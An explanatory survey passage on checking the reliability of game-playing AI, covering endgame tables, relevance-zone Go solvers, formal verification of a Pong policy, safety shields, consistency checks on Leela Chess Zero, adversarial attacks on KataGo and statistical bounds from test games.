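*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts chess engines, which find strong moves in any position but mostly without guarantees, with endgame tables, which are perfect up to a fixed number of pieces. Gomboc and Shelton point out, however, that the widely used Syzygy tables have no data for positions in which castling is still possible. The tables also store misleading values for some positions with captures, because those values compress better, so a program has to search the captures to get the right result. The forced win that takes 1,034 moves counts as a win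 only if one ignores the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side with no capture or pawn move.

Go has no such tables, but a program can sometimes solve a local fight. In a life-and-death problem, one player tries to make a group safe and the other tries to capture it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that prove the answer while ignoring most of the board.

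A black group with two separate empty points inside it is safe whatever happens elsewhere. The group and those two points form a relevance zone, an area in which Black's win doesn't depend on the stones outside. The solver works backwards from such positions and enlarges the zone whenever another point turns out to matter. If White plays outside the zone, Black's winning plan still works, so the solver can dismiss all those moves at once.

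Shih and colleagues tested two versions of the solver on 106 problems from a book by the professional Cho Chikun, with five minutes for each problem. The version that stored results for whole boards solved 68, while the version that stored only the stones inside each zone solved 83, because it could reuse a result whenever the same local pattern appeared. Grouping Go positions is usually risky, but here it loses nothing because the solver has already proved that the stones outside the zone don't matter.

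In two of the seven problems that Shih and colleagues examined closely, the solvers found a winning move that the book doesn't accept. One move saves the group but keeps less territory. The book counts this as a failure, but the solvers only had to save the group. The other move is a second solution that the book missed.

The solvers use a small neural network to choose which moves to search first, and the proofs revealed some of its errors. One problem involves a rare kind of sacrifice, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures some of the opponent's stones in return. The network gave White a value of 0.99, where 1 is a certain win, in a position that Black wins. Shih and colleagues suspect its training games had too few examples of this pattern. The error slowed the solver but couldn't make its proof wrong, because the solver counts a group as safe only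 when no sequence of moves can capture it. A larger network such as KataGo's may not make the same mistakes, but it makes sense to check rare sacrifices for them.

### Proving that a small policy never loses

One can also prove properties of a particular policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this for a 31-node decision tree extracted from a network using VIPER. The tree plays a simplified *Pong* with a wall in place of the opponent. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the bat's position.

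These numbers vary continuously, so nobody can check the states one by one. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it always returns there within 40 steps. The claim then applies again after each return, which means the player never loses. The ball's movement and the tree's choices follow simple linear formulas, so a program called Z3 could search for a starting state that breaks the claim. If no such state exists, the claim is proved.

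The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a state from which it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the bat moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues added a question to the tree so that it chose a safer action in this region. Z3 then found no counterexample, so the repaired tree provably never loses. The original network didn't lose from the state Z3 had found, but they had no way of knowing whether it lost from others.

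Such a proof requires an exact model of the game, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have for the Atari version of *Pong*. For their larger tree of 769 nodes, they could only calculate how far the inputs could change from a given state before the tree chose a different action. This measures how stable a decision is but doesn't show whether it is right. The calculation took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network, a leading tool of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and did not finish within an hour on a fifth.

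Networks are harder to verify because each hidden unit of the usual type either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0, and a proof has to allow for both. With 20 units there are about a million combinations, and with the 256 units in one layer of the first DQN there are about 10⁷⁷. Verification tools can rule out most combinations without examining them, and they have improved since 2018. But a proof about play has to cover many moves, and over 40 moves even 20 units involve 800 such choices. There is no single limit on the size of network that can be verified, because the difficulty also depends on how many states the claim covers. No tool could prove that KataGo always keeps a winning position, because the ring attack shows that it sometimes loses one.

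### Blocking forbidden actions

A different approach leaves the network as it is and adds a separate program that blocks dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this program a shield. Its designers need a precise rule about what must never happen and a finite-state model of how the game or machine can respond. The model can be very rough, but it has to allow for every response that is actually possible.

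Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre flows out. After each change, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. If the controller opens the valve when the tank contains 94 litres, 6 more litres could flow in before it can close the valve again. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

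A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It calculates the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the surroundings do, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states. The tank's game has 602 states, few enough to list. The resulting shield is a state machine that supervises a learned policy, and its safety guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the network or how well it has learned.

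The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action the agent has chosen. If it replaces actions, it has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe ones. The guarantee no longer holds if the real system does something the model excludes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) extends the idea to situations where chance matters, including the arcade game *Pac-Man*. These shields keep to the safety rule with high probability rather than certainty.

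Shields suit dangers that a small model can describe. A similar rule, which stopped KataGo from passing too early, completely defeated the first attack by Wang and colleagues. A shield against losing a large group would need a model of how Go fights end, which is the problem KataGo's network and search are meant to solve.

### Comparing programs with exact answers

Even without a proof about a program, researchers can measure its mistakes wherever they know the right answers. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, compared Leela Chess Zero with endgame tables. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table combines their mistake counts for six kinds of four-piece endgame, 20.6 million positions in total. The weak network in the table had just begun training.

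| Program | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Weak network with 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.8% |
| Strong network alone | 47,581 | 0.2% |
| Strong network with 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

The strong network with search made about one mistake per 29,000 positions. More than half of these mistakes came from endgames with one pawn on each side, and none came from endgames with one rook on each side. Search corrected most of the network's errors but occasionally introduced new ones. In one position, the network alone ranked a winning pawn move first, but the search ranked a drawing king move first until it had run about 2,700 simulations.

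Four-piece endgames are easy by the standards of chess. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that Haque and colleagues also found some difficult five-piece endgames that were far beyond even the best Leela network with deep search. It also cites a study of Awari, a board game with a complete table. In that study, two leading programs previously thought almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

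Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate regions. A solver can analyse each region exactly and combine the results. In the 22 hardest problems, White can win by half a point, but usually with only one or two moves. With 100 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in 77% of these problems. Accuracy improved with more search at first but then began to fall, and some problems remained unsolved at 102,400 simulations. In one, KataGo spent nearly all of its search on a losing move.

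KataGo did better on easier positions from the same kind of endgame. In one set of matches against the solver, it kept the win in 90.8% of the winning positions it started from. A half-point mistake rarely matters in an ordinary game, but it decides a close one. Someone studying such an endgame with KataGo therefore can't assume that its first choice is correct.

### Looking for contradictions

Nobody knows the correct value of most chess positions, but a program's estimates can still be checked for consistency. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave Leela Chess Zero pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the two estimates for a pair differ widely, at least one is wrong, though the test can't show which.

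In a position without pawns or castling, for example, rotating the board doesn't change the position's value. Swapping the two sides' positions and whose turn it is also leaves the value the same for the player to move. Making the only legal move shouldn't change the expected result. Neither should making the best move, so the program's estimate shouldn't change much after the move it recommends. The table shows how often the estimates differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

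| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

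Fluri and colleagues also searched for larger contradictions by repeatedly altering positions, and found up to nine times as many large failures as with random sampling. The rates in the table therefore describe the positions sampled, and someone who looks for bad cases will find them more often.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a program is accurate. A program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of them.

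### Searching for the worst opponent

An adversarial policy also searches for bad cases, but over whole games, and its results give a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and each player takes Black in half the games. Two perfect players would then average 0.5 each. KataGo, at 4,096 simulations per move, averaged only 0.027 against the ring attacker, so its exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

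An upper bound requires a calculation that covers every reply, like the one for limit hold'em. An attack cannot give an upper bound because a better attacker may exist, as the retrained ring attackers showed.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports tests of a network with hand-derived rules for winning with a king and a rook against a lone king. Even in this tiny game, the result depended heavily on which defences were tested. The network forced checkmate in 61.79% of cases against one particular defender, but in only 8.66% when the test covered every possible defence.

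### What test games can show

Ordinary test games are the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose a program has the same probability p of failing in every game, and the games are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 games without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The network from which Bastani and colleagues extracted their tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, which is consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million games without a failure.

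The games have to be independent. If two programs never randomise and always start from the same position, 1,000 games between them are the same game repeated 1,000 times. OpenAI Five's 42 losses to the public came from 29 teams, so 13 were to teams that had already beaten it. Those teams may have been strong, or they may have found a strategy that worked and used it again.

The calculation also assumes that future opponents will resemble those in the test, because p depends on both players. Suppose again that a Go program always loses from a type of position found in one ordinary game in a million. It has a 99.9% chance of playing 1,000 test games without meeting that position, and the rule would then put its failure rate below 0.3%. That bound is correct for ordinary opponents, but the test does not measure how hard it is for an opponent to learn to reach the position.

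Changing the game breaks the same assumption. Testing the *Pong* agents more against the usual opponent would have given a more precise estimate of how well they play the usual game, but it would not have shown how badly they play when the opponent stands still.

How much evidence is enough therefore depends on what someone wants to use the program for.

| Use | Evidence that supports relying on the program | What remains uncertain |
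|---|---|---|
| Analysis partner | Exact tables and local solvers where they apply, and low error rates against them in similar positions | Rare patterns, and endgames that half a point decides |
| Opponent in ordinary play | Many independent games against varied players | Players with a very different style |
| Play against someone seeking a flaw | A proof or a calculated limit on exploitability; failed attacks are much weaker evidence | Without a proof, any attack that nobody has tried |
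| Play under changed rules | Tests under the new rules, or a proof that covers them | Any change that the tests or proof leave out |
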